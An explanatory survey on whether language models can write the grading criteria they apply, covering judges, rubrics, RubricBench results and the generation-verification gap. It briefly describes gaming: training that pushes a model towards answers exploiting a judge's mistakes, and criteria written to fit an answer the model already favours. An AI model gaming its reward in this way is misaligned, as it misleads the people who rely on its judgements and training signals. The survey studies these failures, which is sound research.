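# Recognising and producing good principles: whether language models can write the criteria they are able to apply

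## What is the difference between recognising a good principle and producing one?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. They also use language models to mark other models' answers. The marking is more accurate when the model has good written criteria, but writing them takes expert time for every new task, so researchers have asked whether models could write the criteria themselves. They may not be able to, because a model may recognise a good criterion, and even use it correctly, without being able to come up with it.

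### Judges, rewards and rubrics

Researchers call a language model that grades answers a judge. The judge receives a prompt (the user's request) and one or more answers, and it returns a score or names the better answer. The judge serves as a reward model when developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's answers. Many reward models return only a number, while "generative" reward models write a critique that includes the score.

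Researchers usually test a judge on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. A judge that agrees with the label on 80 out of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 80 per cent, while random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a simple program can often check the result and assign the reward. No such program exists for a letter of condolence or a travel plan, so a reward model has to supply the reward instead.

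A criterion is one written standard for judging an answer, such as "avoids jargon". A principle is a criterion stated as a general rule, and it can guide conduct as well as judgement. The written principles in Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, do both. A rubric, a term from education, is a list of criteria for one task, usually written as yes-or-no checks and sometimes weighted. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric as a way of turning an implicit sense of quality into explicit standards that different markers can apply with the same result.

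In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) use probability notation to relate general principles to specific rubrics. A set of general principles is like a prior, P(R), a view of what matters before anyone has read the prompt. A rubric is like the same view once the prompt x is known, P(R|x). They acknowledge that the notation is mostly a convenience, since few real systems calculate these probabilities. It does capture the step models have trouble with, getting from "be helpful" to what would help this particular user.

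### Three abilities

Producing a good principle can require working out what a request leaves unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of preference pairs with human-written rubrics, includes a request for a walking tour for elderly visitors. A good rubric for this request requires rest breaks and accessible routes, which the prompt doesn't mention but anyone who pictures the visitors will think of.

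Suppose a judge is given two answers. One is a long, well-formatted itinerary with twelve sights and a climb to the castle. The other covers five sights on level ground, with a bench or a café between stops. The judge can handle criteria for these answers in three different ways.

Recognition is telling a good criterion from a bad one when shown both. For example, a model is shown "Does the plan include regular rest breaks?" and "Does the plan cover at least ten sights?" and says which belongs in a rubric for elderly visitors. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests this ability strictly, using 200 pairs of rubrics for each benchmark. Each pair has a sound rubric and an inferior one to which another model has added a single plausible-looking but harmful criterion. The score is the share of pairs in which the tested model picks the sound rubric, with half credit for a tie.

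Applying a criterion means using one that has been supplied to judge an answer. For example, the model is given the question about rest breaks and the twelve-sight itinerary, and it has to read the itinerary and reply "no". It does not have to decide whether rest breaks matter.

To produce a principle, the model has to write the criterion itself, working only from the prompt. A weak rubric for the walking tour might include criteria for clarity, historical accuracy and opening times. Each of these is reasonable, but a judge could apply all of them correctly and still prefer the plan with the climb to the castle. The rubric lacks a criterion it needs, so a reader who checks it line by line will find no faulty line.

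The gap between recognition and production shows up even with single words. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studies words that language models fail to produce. In one comparison of four models, the missed words that a model could still recognise outnumbered those it could not by 10.0 to 1 in English and 4.3 to 1 in Chinese. However, a recognition test with easy wrong options overstates what a model can recognise, and under a stricter test the unrecognised words outnumbered the recognised ones in Chinese. A word is also much smaller than a criterion. Still, the pattern resembles having a name on the tip of one's tongue, and it makes it unsafe to infer that a model that can recognise a good rubric could have written it.

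A judge needs less ability than one might expect to apply a standard it has been given. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tests a judge first without the rubric, and then without the official answer as well. On questions that a judge can check only against a key, the scores kept just 30 to 36 per cent of their former spread, so good and bad answers scored much the same. Scores on a mathematics question, which the judge could work out for itself, kept all of their spread. According to the study, grading without a rubric requires the judge to answer the question itself.

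A correct rubric does not guarantee a correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a programming request for which the human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets. One answer supplied the whole function and the other only a patch. The judge wrote that the second answer failed the requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Better criteria would not have prevented that error, which is why studies of how well models write criteria usually hold the judge fixed and change only the source of the rubric.

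Such studies compare self-written criteria, which a model writes and then judges with, against a reference rubric, a human-written rubric that serves as the standard. The rubric gap is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two. Another measure is how many of the human criteria the model found, and the two measures can disagree. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rewarded a rubric writer for leading a judge to the right verdicts. The verdicts improved, but the rubrics became less like those of experts. A rubric can therefore lead a judge to the right winner even if a person would not recognise it as a statement of what the task requires.

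*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also draws the line between application and production formally, by treating a standard as a set of acceptable items. Executing the standard means deciding whether a given item belongs to the set, and authoring it means producing something that marks out the whole set.

### Where the question came from

The question in its current form comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 paper by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wanted a reward model that could handle any kind of request, including the many for which no rule or known answer exists. The section "Unpinning Principles from Understanding to Generation" bases its argument on the difference between two equations.

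In the first, the principles come from outside:

C ~ r(x, y₁…yₙ, p₁…pₘ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the answers, p₁ to pₘ are the principles, and r is the reward model. C is the critique, the text that contains the scores. The sign "~" means the model samples the critique, so a second run may give a different one. The principles are chosen beforehand, and the model's task is to understand and use them.

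In the second, the model starts one step earlier:

p₁…pₘ ~ g(x, y₁…yₙ), and then C ~ r(x, y₁…yₙ, p₁…pₘ)

The new function g writes the principles. (The paper calls it p, which is easy to confuse with the principles.) It shares its parameters with r, so one model reads the prompt and the answers, writes down what should count, and then writes a critique on that basis. Writing the principles is now part of judging rather than a preparatory step, so further training of the judge can improve them too. A preliminary test gave Liu and colleagues a practical reason for wanting this. Principles that the models wrote for themselves barely helped, while principles filtered for leading to correct verdicts clearly helped.

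In the terms used above, the move from "understanding" to "generation" is a move from application to production. Recognition appears in neither equation. The preliminary test did not involve recognition by the model either, because the researchers sorted the good principles from the bad by checking the resulting verdicts against the labels. The DeepSeek "principles" are also closer to a rubric than to a constitution, because the model writes a new set for each prompt.

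### Criteria written before and after seeing the answers

In the second equation, the answers y₁ to yₙ are inputs to g, so the model reads them before it writes any principles. Criteria written this way are answer-aware, whereas answer-blind criteria are written from the prompt alone.

Answer-aware criteria are easier to write, partly because the answers supply the ideas. A model that would not otherwise write a criterion about rest breaks can write one after reading the second walking tour, which includes benches. Writing criteria this way is closer to recognising a good principle than to producing one.

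The other, more troubling reason is that a model that has read both tours may already favour one and write criteria to match. If it favours the long itinerary, it may write "covers at least ten sights". The judge then correctly finds that the long itinerary passes and the short one fails, but this doesn't test which is better, because the criterion was written to fit the long one. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by having human annotators write rubrics without access to the answers, and by excluding any criterion that depended on features of a particular answer.

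The temptation grows when the writer also knows which answer won. Liu and Wang point out that several systems build their training material by showing a strong "teacher" model which answer was preferred and which was rejected, then asking for criteria that separate them. A smaller model then has to learn to write the same criteria from the prompt alone, although the teacher used information that the prompt does not contain. In Liu and Wang's own system, the teacher writes its rubric from the prompt and scores each answer separately. The system uses the label only afterwards, to decide which examples to keep. Those examples record reasoning towards a judgement, whereas the other method can produce a justification of a known result.

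Comparing answers can also miss requirements. If both walking tours leave out toilets, a rubric drawn from the contrast between them will leave them out too. Liu and Wang make this point about any requirement that all the observed answers meet or all of them miss. They add that a model trained on such rubrics may inherit the bias even if it later writes rubrics from the prompt alone.

Criteria written without seeing the answers can still be specific. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write an evaluation plan from the instruction alone, so that the plan would contain the steps for judging but no judgments. In their example, a user wants a pub's name and type extracted from a short description. The plan includes a check for information that the user did not request. One answer adds the location and price range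 and the other does not, so this check decides between them.

Looking at the answers can still help in writing criteria. A criterion that every answer satisfies cannot help choose between them, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, attribute the weakness of self-written rubrics to such criteria. Models tend to list clarity and completeness when asked what makes a good response, but they produce sharper criteria when asked what distinguishes two particular answers. Their system collects criteria from old preference pairs in this way. For a new prompt, it selects from that collection before receiving any answers.

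Some methods fall between the two kinds. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the rubric writer a question and an example of a good answer, for guidance only, but not the answers that the judge will score. Results from this set-up, or from the DeepSeek one, are only weak evidence about whether a model can produce criteria from a prompt alone.

### Criteria as rewards

A poor rubric used once gives one poor verdict. The consequences are larger when the rubric supplies the reward in training, because the model then learns to give the answers that the rubric favours. The basic formula, as Shan and Shao give it, is a weighted sum:

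reward(x, y) = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₖ·sₖ

Each s is the judge's score for answer y on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" (for common mistakes), and gives each a weight. A criterion is essential if leaving it out makes the answer invalid.

Suppose the walking-tour rubric gives 5 points for rest breaks, 5 for an accessible route, 2 for historical interest and 1 for a clear layout. The level tour with benches earns all 13 points, and the tour that climbs to the castle earns 3. Without the criteria for rest breaks and accessibility, which the prompt never mentioned, both tours earn 3, so training doesn't reward the model for planning around tired walkers. If the rubric writer then adds 2 points for covering at least ten sights, the castle tour wins 5 to 3, and the model learns to write more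 tours like it.

Developers have begun to rely on rewards of this kind for their main models. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how, for tasks that are hard to check, the company replaced conventional reward models that output only a number with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model. Shan and Shao find signs of similar practices in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, three other Chinese model families, though the documentation is often partial.

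DeepSeek trains the model to answer and to judge its own answers at the same time. The rubric is then one of the few parts of the process that can provide a view of the task from outside the model. If the model also wrote the rubric and had not thought of rest breaks when planning the tour, it might well leave them out of the rubric too.

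## Is judging an answer easier for a model than writing it?

A model's grades of its own answers are useful only if it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Many people expect that it can, because it is often easier to notice that a story is dull than to write a lively one. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference in difficulty between writing an answer and checking or judging one. Most research on the gap concerns answers rather than criteria, and the results depend a good deal on the task and on how researchers measure it.

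### A definition and a small example

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap using a single scale for both abilities. Let x be a prompt, y an answer and Q(x, y) the quality of that answer, from 0 to 1. The model's ability to generate is the average quality of one answer:

G = E[Q(x, y)]

Here E stands for the average over prompts and over the answers that the model might write. Now the model writes N answers to the same prompt and picks the one it ranks highest, y*. Its ability to verify is the average quality of its picks:

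V(N) = E[Q(x, y*)]

The gap is V(N) − G. If it is above zero for some N, the model can select better answers than it typically writes.

Suppose a model plans walking tours for elderly visitors. Half of its tours are good, with a quality of 0.8, and half are poor, with a quality of 0.4, so G is 0.6. The model now writes two tours and picks one. Both are good a quarter of the time and both are poor a quarter of the time, and in those cases the choice makes no difference. In the remaining half there is one of each. If the model picks the good tour from 80 per cent of these mixed pairs, the average quality of its picks is

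0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.66

The gap is 0.06. A perfect judge would reach 0.70, while choosing by coin toss would leave the average at 0.60. More drafts help a good judge. With four tours to choose from, a perfect judge would reach 0.775, because all four are poor only one time in sixteen.

Motwani and colleagues prove that, for two answers, the gap always equals the average difference in quality between two of the model's answers multiplied by the judge's skill above chance. The measure of skill gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. In the example, the average difference is 0.2 and the skill is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the gap is again 0.06. The gap is therefore zero if all the answers are equally good or if the judge can't tell them apart. It is negative if the judge prefers the worse answers, which can happen when training has pushed the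 model towards answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

A positive gap is a weaker result than the phrase "judging is easier than writing" suggests. Even a weak judge, right about only 55 per cent of the mixed pairs, produces a gap of 0.01. The size of the gap also depends on how much the model can still improve. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a model that is 99 per cent accurate cannot gain more than one percentage point. They therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain still possible.

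### Search and inspection

The usual explanation for the gap is that only writing an answer requires a search. One example is the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, when only some of the towns are joined by roads. With ten towns and a fixed starting point, there are 362,880 orders in which to visit the other nine. Checking a proposed trip takes far less work, because it only requires confirming that each town appears once and that the ten roads exist. Anyone who can check a trip can also find one eventually by testing candidates, so the difference is in how much work the search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether some method can always avoid such a long search, and most specialists expect that none can.

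*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same argument to reasoning, describing a solution as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. A model writing the solution has to find a chain that is valid throughout, one word at a time, while a model checking it only has to see whether the given steps follow. Motwani and colleagues argue that the search is even harder in fiction, because a story should be both good and unlike existing stories.

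This argument does not apply where judging an answer takes as much work as writing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022) gives the example of a proposal for solving climate change. Evaluating it may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

A check that is simple in principle can also be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues had models write many solutions to 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, judge them, and keep the ones they rated highly. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles without this filtering, which raised the figure by 17 percentage points. Filtering gave the 7-billion-parameter version no improvement. Song and colleagues suggest that most models were trained on many examples of people checking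 mathematics but few of people checking sudokus, though they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

In school mathematics, the smallest models did not gain from their own verdicts, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the computing used for initial training, at least with the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict. When Song and colleagues paired different models as writer and judge, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

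They then trained models on the answers the models had selected, and repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, the gap fell almost to zero and the answers became less varied. This fits the product formula, since choosing between answers gains nothing once they are all alike. The figures are old, because the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula doesn't depend on a model's age.

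### Recognising a fact

Song and colleagues expected trivia questions to be an exception, because a model has either learned a fact or not. They tested this on 3,610 questions and found gaps of less than one percentage point at every model size.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a clear gap between judging and answering when the questions were about facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could have seen them before. After each pass through the training text, they asked the model for the cure and, separately, whether a proposed cure was correct. All the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could supply them. The gap usually closed with more training. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to answer much faster than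 the ability to judge.

Similar gaps appear in much larger models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect ones. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference to either ability.

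Davidson and colleagues attribute the earlier trivia result to the popularity of the facts, which models have read about so often that they are now as good at writing the answers as at judging them. A difference in method could also matter. Song and colleagues let a model choose only among its own answers, so it can pick the correct one only if it has already produced it. Davidson and colleagues supply the answer to be judged. A model that recognises a name but would never produce it therefore shows a large gap on Davidson and colleagues' test and none on Song and colleagues'.

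### The Generative AI Paradox

A well-known set of experiments seemed to show the opposite, that models write better than they understand. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4 and similar systems could produce expert-looking work yet make mistakes that hardly anyone would make. They proposed that models learn to generate such work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. To test this, they measured understanding in two ways.

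In the selective test, a model chooses the correct answer from several candidates. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people took this test on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and reasoning about everyday situations. Crowd workers also judged whether answers written by the models and by people were correct. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 datasets.

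On a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were plainly off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both cases.

In the interrogative test, a model answers questions about something it has just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three people who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. People who read the models' texts answered such questions more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues did not test people on their own writing, but assumed they would do even better.

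West and colleagues suggest several causes, including the way models learn. Training rewards a model for reproducing text, and encourages understanding only where it helps the model do that. People usually have to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert.

These results are compatible with a generation-verification gap. The hypothesis compares models with people. It predicts that if a model and a person write equally well, the person will understand better, which can be true even of a model that judges better than it writes. In the experiments with pictures, the models that matched pictures to captions did worse than people but were still more accurate than the image generator. The experiments do show that a high score against weak alternatives is little evidence of how well a model can decide close cases. The scores come from 2023 models and don't show how well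 current models would do.

### Learning to verify without learning to write

If models can learn to write good answers without learning to judge them, the reverse might also be possible. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, even if it scores each answer by its own likelihood of writing that answer.

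A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. An implicit reward model turns these probabilities into scores:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer after training, π₀(y|x) is its probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. An answer receives a high score if training has made it more likely. So it seems that the model cannot learn to score correct answers highly without also learning to write them. Other researchers had suggested that this extra requirement is a reason implicit reward models often judge less accurately than explicit ones, which calculate the score in a separate output layer.

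Razin and colleagues show that the extra burden can be very small. Suppose the judge has to score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Their theorem establishes that a model can do this while the total probability of its correct answers satisfies

π(correct|x) ≤ π₀(correct|x) · exp(δ/β)

The factor exp(δ/β) stays the same however hard the problem is. If the factor is 10 and the model initially had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, its chance after training can still be no better than one in a hundred million. The model would then perfectly judge answers it would almost never write. This is possible because the score measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, which can grow tenfold and still be tiny.

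The proof constructs a model with these properties, but it does not guarantee that ordinary training will produce one. To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a network, and the model compared an ordering of the network's points that formed a cycle with one that did not. On new examples, the implicit reward model was right 99.3 per cent of the time and an explicit one 98.0 per cent. When asked to write cycles, the implicit model produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

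This is a narrow test, with one small model and an artificial task. In other settings, learning to judge does help a model with its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to check their own solutions became much better at checking them and could also check other models' solutions. They got better at finding and correcting errors in their own reasoning as well. Models trained only to write solutions improved just slightly at checking them overall, and some got worse.

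### Training a model on its own judgement

Motwani and colleagues tested whether the gap extends to creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They claim that it does, that it grows with the number of drafts and the size of the model, and that training can exploit it.

The experiments for the first two claims used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. Judgments from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, served as the measure of true quality. The chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with each increase in the number of drafts and was always larger for the 8B model.

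To test the third claim, they trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion, whether the story followed the prompt, and they added another every 100 steps until there were thirteen. The newest criterion always carried half the weight.

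The researchers chose this schedule because when they trained on one criterion alone, the stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The order of the criteria did not matter much, since three random orders worked at least as well as the one they had planned.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. On FictionBench, a set of writing prompts judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model won 73.9 per cent of the time. A model trained on the whole rubric at once, with a single score per story as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, won 57.5 per cent. The new method also raised the 4B model's win rate against the larger 8B model from 12.1 to 40 per cent.

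Larger models gained more from the method, as the second claim would predict. The win rate against the untrained version rose from 54.6 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 per cent for one with 14 billion. The method also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the single-score method. However, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored stories against a rubric, the average for the trained model fell from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100, although Claude preferred the trained model's stories in most direct comparisons.

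The model improved without a stronger teacher or new human ratings, but people had written the thirteen criteria it applied, such as whether the characters have believable goals and whether the ending feels earned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from applying criteria, but it provides no evidence that the model could have written them. Motwani and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of criteria to future work.

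### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A judge can prefer one answer to another without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing how good the same model was at writing an answer, detecting whether an answer has a flaw, and describing the flaw. The model's main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One was to take the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. The other was to have the model critique each summary, have people judge whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and take the summary with the less serious problem. Both methods generally improved on a single draft, but the model's ratings led to better choices than its written critiques, and the difference did not shrink in larger models.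 Saunders and colleagues infer that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words.

People checked the critiques before counting them but did not check the ratings. This gave the critiques an advantage, which makes the result stronger. But the result may have another explanation. The models had learned from summaries by many different people, so a model might recognise a careless writer's style without noticing any particular mistake. The pattern also depended on the task, as critiques led to better choices than ratings in adding large numbers and in a reading comprehension test.

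Writing an answer-blind criterion demands more than writing a critique, because the model has no finished summary to look at and must anticipate what could go wrong in answers that do not exist yet. To write "Does the plan include regular rest breaks?", a model must search through everything that might matter to elderly visitors, just as it must search for a good tour. Writing a criterion is therefore a form of generation, even though the criterion is used for judging, so a model's skill at judging answers is not enough to show whether it can write the criteria.

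The definition of a Hamiltonian cycle includes the criteria for checking an answer, since the route must visit every town once and follow a road at every step. A request for a walking tour doesn't include such criteria, so the model has to write its own. It could write several rubrics and pick the best, as it does with stories, but it would then need a standard for judging rubrics. It would also be choosing only among its own drafts, so if none of them mentions rest breaks, even a perfect judge of rubrics could not pick one that does.

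## How much worse are judgements when the model writes its own criteria?

A missing criterion does harm only when it changes the verdict. RubricBench, published by Zhang and colleagues in March 2026, measures how often this happens. On average, the seven models tested as judges picked the better answer in 56 per cent of pairs with their own criteria and in 83 per cent with human criteria. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers chose the pairs and whether human rubrics should be the standard.

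### The pairs and the human rubrics

RubricBench contains 1,147 preference pairs from three existing collections of human preferences. Just over a third come from general conversation, nearly a quarter from programming, and nearly a quarter from science and mathematics. The rest test safety or following exact instructions. Most pairs in such collections are easy to judge, so Zhang and colleagues kept only those that were hard in at least one of three ways.

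In some pairs, the prompt makes several demands, including unstated ones. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents calls for an answer without jargon. In other pairs, the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. The remaining pairs depend on reasoning, and the judge has to check the steps as well as the conclusion because an answer can reach the right conclusion through faulty steps.

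Nine experienced annotators wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone. Two of them worked on each prompt independently, and a senior reviewer combined their drafts, keeping only criteria with consensus. A finished rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks, usually 4 to 6. It covers the essential requirements and leaves out anything that would merely improve an answer.

Each judge then compared the same pairs under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The model, its instructions and its settings stayed the same.

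### The size of the gap

The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent. The last column is the rubric gap.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
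| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Even for Gemini-3-Pro, which has the smallest gap, the human rubrics led to about 250 more correct verdicts out of 1,147. The gap is not much smaller for stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, is the worst judge in every column except the first, but its gap is close to the average. Writing a rubric, compared with using none, helped six of the seven judges by a modest 1.6 to 6.5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points.

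The gap was widest for safety. Gemini-3-Flash chose the right answer in 25 per cent of the safety pairs when it used criteria it had written in response to one common type of rubric prompt, and in 91 per cent when it used the human criteria. In one pair, the user asks for an explicit description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric requires a polite refusal. The model-written rubric requires all the details the user requested, so a judge that applies it faithfully will choose the answer people rejected.

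Zhang and colleagues tested whether the judges were just better at using human rubrics than their own, for instance because people write more clearly. Two people judged 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric. They were right 92 per cent of the time with the human rubrics and 61 per cent with Gemini's. Gemini itself scored 83 and 54 per cent on the same pairs. The people's accuracy fell about as much as Gemini's, so the fault lies in the rubrics. However, nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini's criteria misled the two people or just failed to help them.

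More compute did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57 per cent. Letting the models revise their rubrics did not help either: after two rounds, accuracy had fallen by a percentage point for GPT-4o-mini and risen by 0.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash.

Adding human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, well above its result with its own full rubric, and 85.3 per cent with eight. The flat results with model-written rubrics suggest that a model leaves out much the same things each time.

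### Missing and surplus criteria

To see what was wrong with the model's rubrics, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human ones, criterion by criterion. They measured recall, the share of human criteria that the model also wrote, and the unmatched rate, the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion.

Suppose the human rubric for the walking tour has five criteria and the model writes fifteen. Four of the fifteen match a human criterion, but two of these are different wordings of the check for historical interest and the other two both concern the tour's length. The model has therefore found two of the five human criteria:

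recall = 2 / 5 = 40 per cent

unmatched rate = 11 / 15 = 73 per cent

Real results are similar. Zhang and colleagues tried five published methods of prompting a model for a rubric. Recall ranged from 26 to 54 per cent, and the unmatched rate from 54 to 76 per cent. OpenRubric produced the longest rubrics, with an average of 15.4 criteria. They covered 47.5 per cent of the human criteria and had an unmatched rate of 72.6 per cent. RocketEval's rubrics averaged only 4.4 criteria, fewer of them unmatched, but covered just 35.4 per cent of the human ones. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people have selected, had the highest recall.

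Two criteria count as a match only if they would pass and fail essentially the same answers, so "Is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match a check for one particular concept. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human experts on 79 per cent of a sample of 200 criteria.

Most of the unmatched criteria seem to have some bearing on the task, so "hallucinations", Zhang and colleagues' term for them, is too harsh. In a separate analysis, the researchers had another model rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9 per cent of model-written criteria and 10.1 per cent of human ones. The unmatched criteria can still distort the judgement when a judge counts passes, because enough of them can outweigh an important criterion, such as a check for rest breaks.

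Some model-written rubrics also repeat a false assumption in the user's request. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that organises data differently, and wants it to "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric requires an answer to acknowledge this, specify which queries it supports and include code for those. The model's rubric treats the demand as achievable and adds other requirements, such as a specific software library that the user never mentioned.

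One answer to this request offers a partial converter and claims it is complete. The other explains the problem and proposes code for a limited set of queries. The human rubric favours the second answer, which is honest, but the model's rubric favours the first. The same thing happens when a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it ranks an answer that makes up a rate of 3 per cent above one that asks.

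### Mistakes with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, no judge scored much above 85 per cent. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, Gemini scored 9 points lower than people using the same human rubrics. This gap roughly measures how much it lost by applying them poorly. Its score fell another 29 points when it used its own rubrics.

A typical mistake is to treat an essential requirement as one criterion among many. When a user asked for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, the judge noted that neither answer met this requirement, then chose the one that met more of the other criteria. For the SQL converter, a judge with the human rubric gave most weight to whether the code would compile. It chose a program that compiled but had only comments where the conversion should have been.

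Other errors have nothing to do with the judge's skill. In one case, two answers about drinking enough water both met every criterion in the human rubric, so the judge made up another to break the tie. Sun and colleagues later examined 42 RubricBench pairs that a judge got wrong both with the human rubrics and with criteria from their own system. They attributed 19 to the judge's limits, such as failing to check a chemistry calculation. Another 18 were matters of taste, and 5 probably had the wrong label. Even a perfect rubric would therefore not produce a score of 100 per cent.

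### Pairs that mislead the judge

Without a rubric, two of the judges in the first table did worse than random guessing, which is possible because of how the pairs were selected. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 60 out of 100 ordinary pairs. The judge scores 60 per cent on those pairs, but zero if researchers keep only the pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

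RubricBench contains many pairs of this kind, so its results do not describe everyday judging. They may also overstate the benefit of using any rubric, because almost any checklist makes a judge look at something other than length and polish. This could be why DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the lowest score without a rubric, gained so much from its own criteria.

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues published a second set of measurements on the same pairs. They confirmed the rubric gap for the one judge they tested with human rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 59.0 per cent with its own criteria and 83.1 with the human ones. The gap of 24.1 points is a little smaller than the 28.3 that Zhang and colleagues found for the same model. But when Sun and colleagues compared self-written criteria with no criteria, they found no benefit on average:

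| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 |

Two judges did better with their own criteria than without them, and three did worse. GPT-5.4, a stronger model tested separately, did slightly worse, scoring 60.3 per cent with its own criteria and 61.1 per cent without them.

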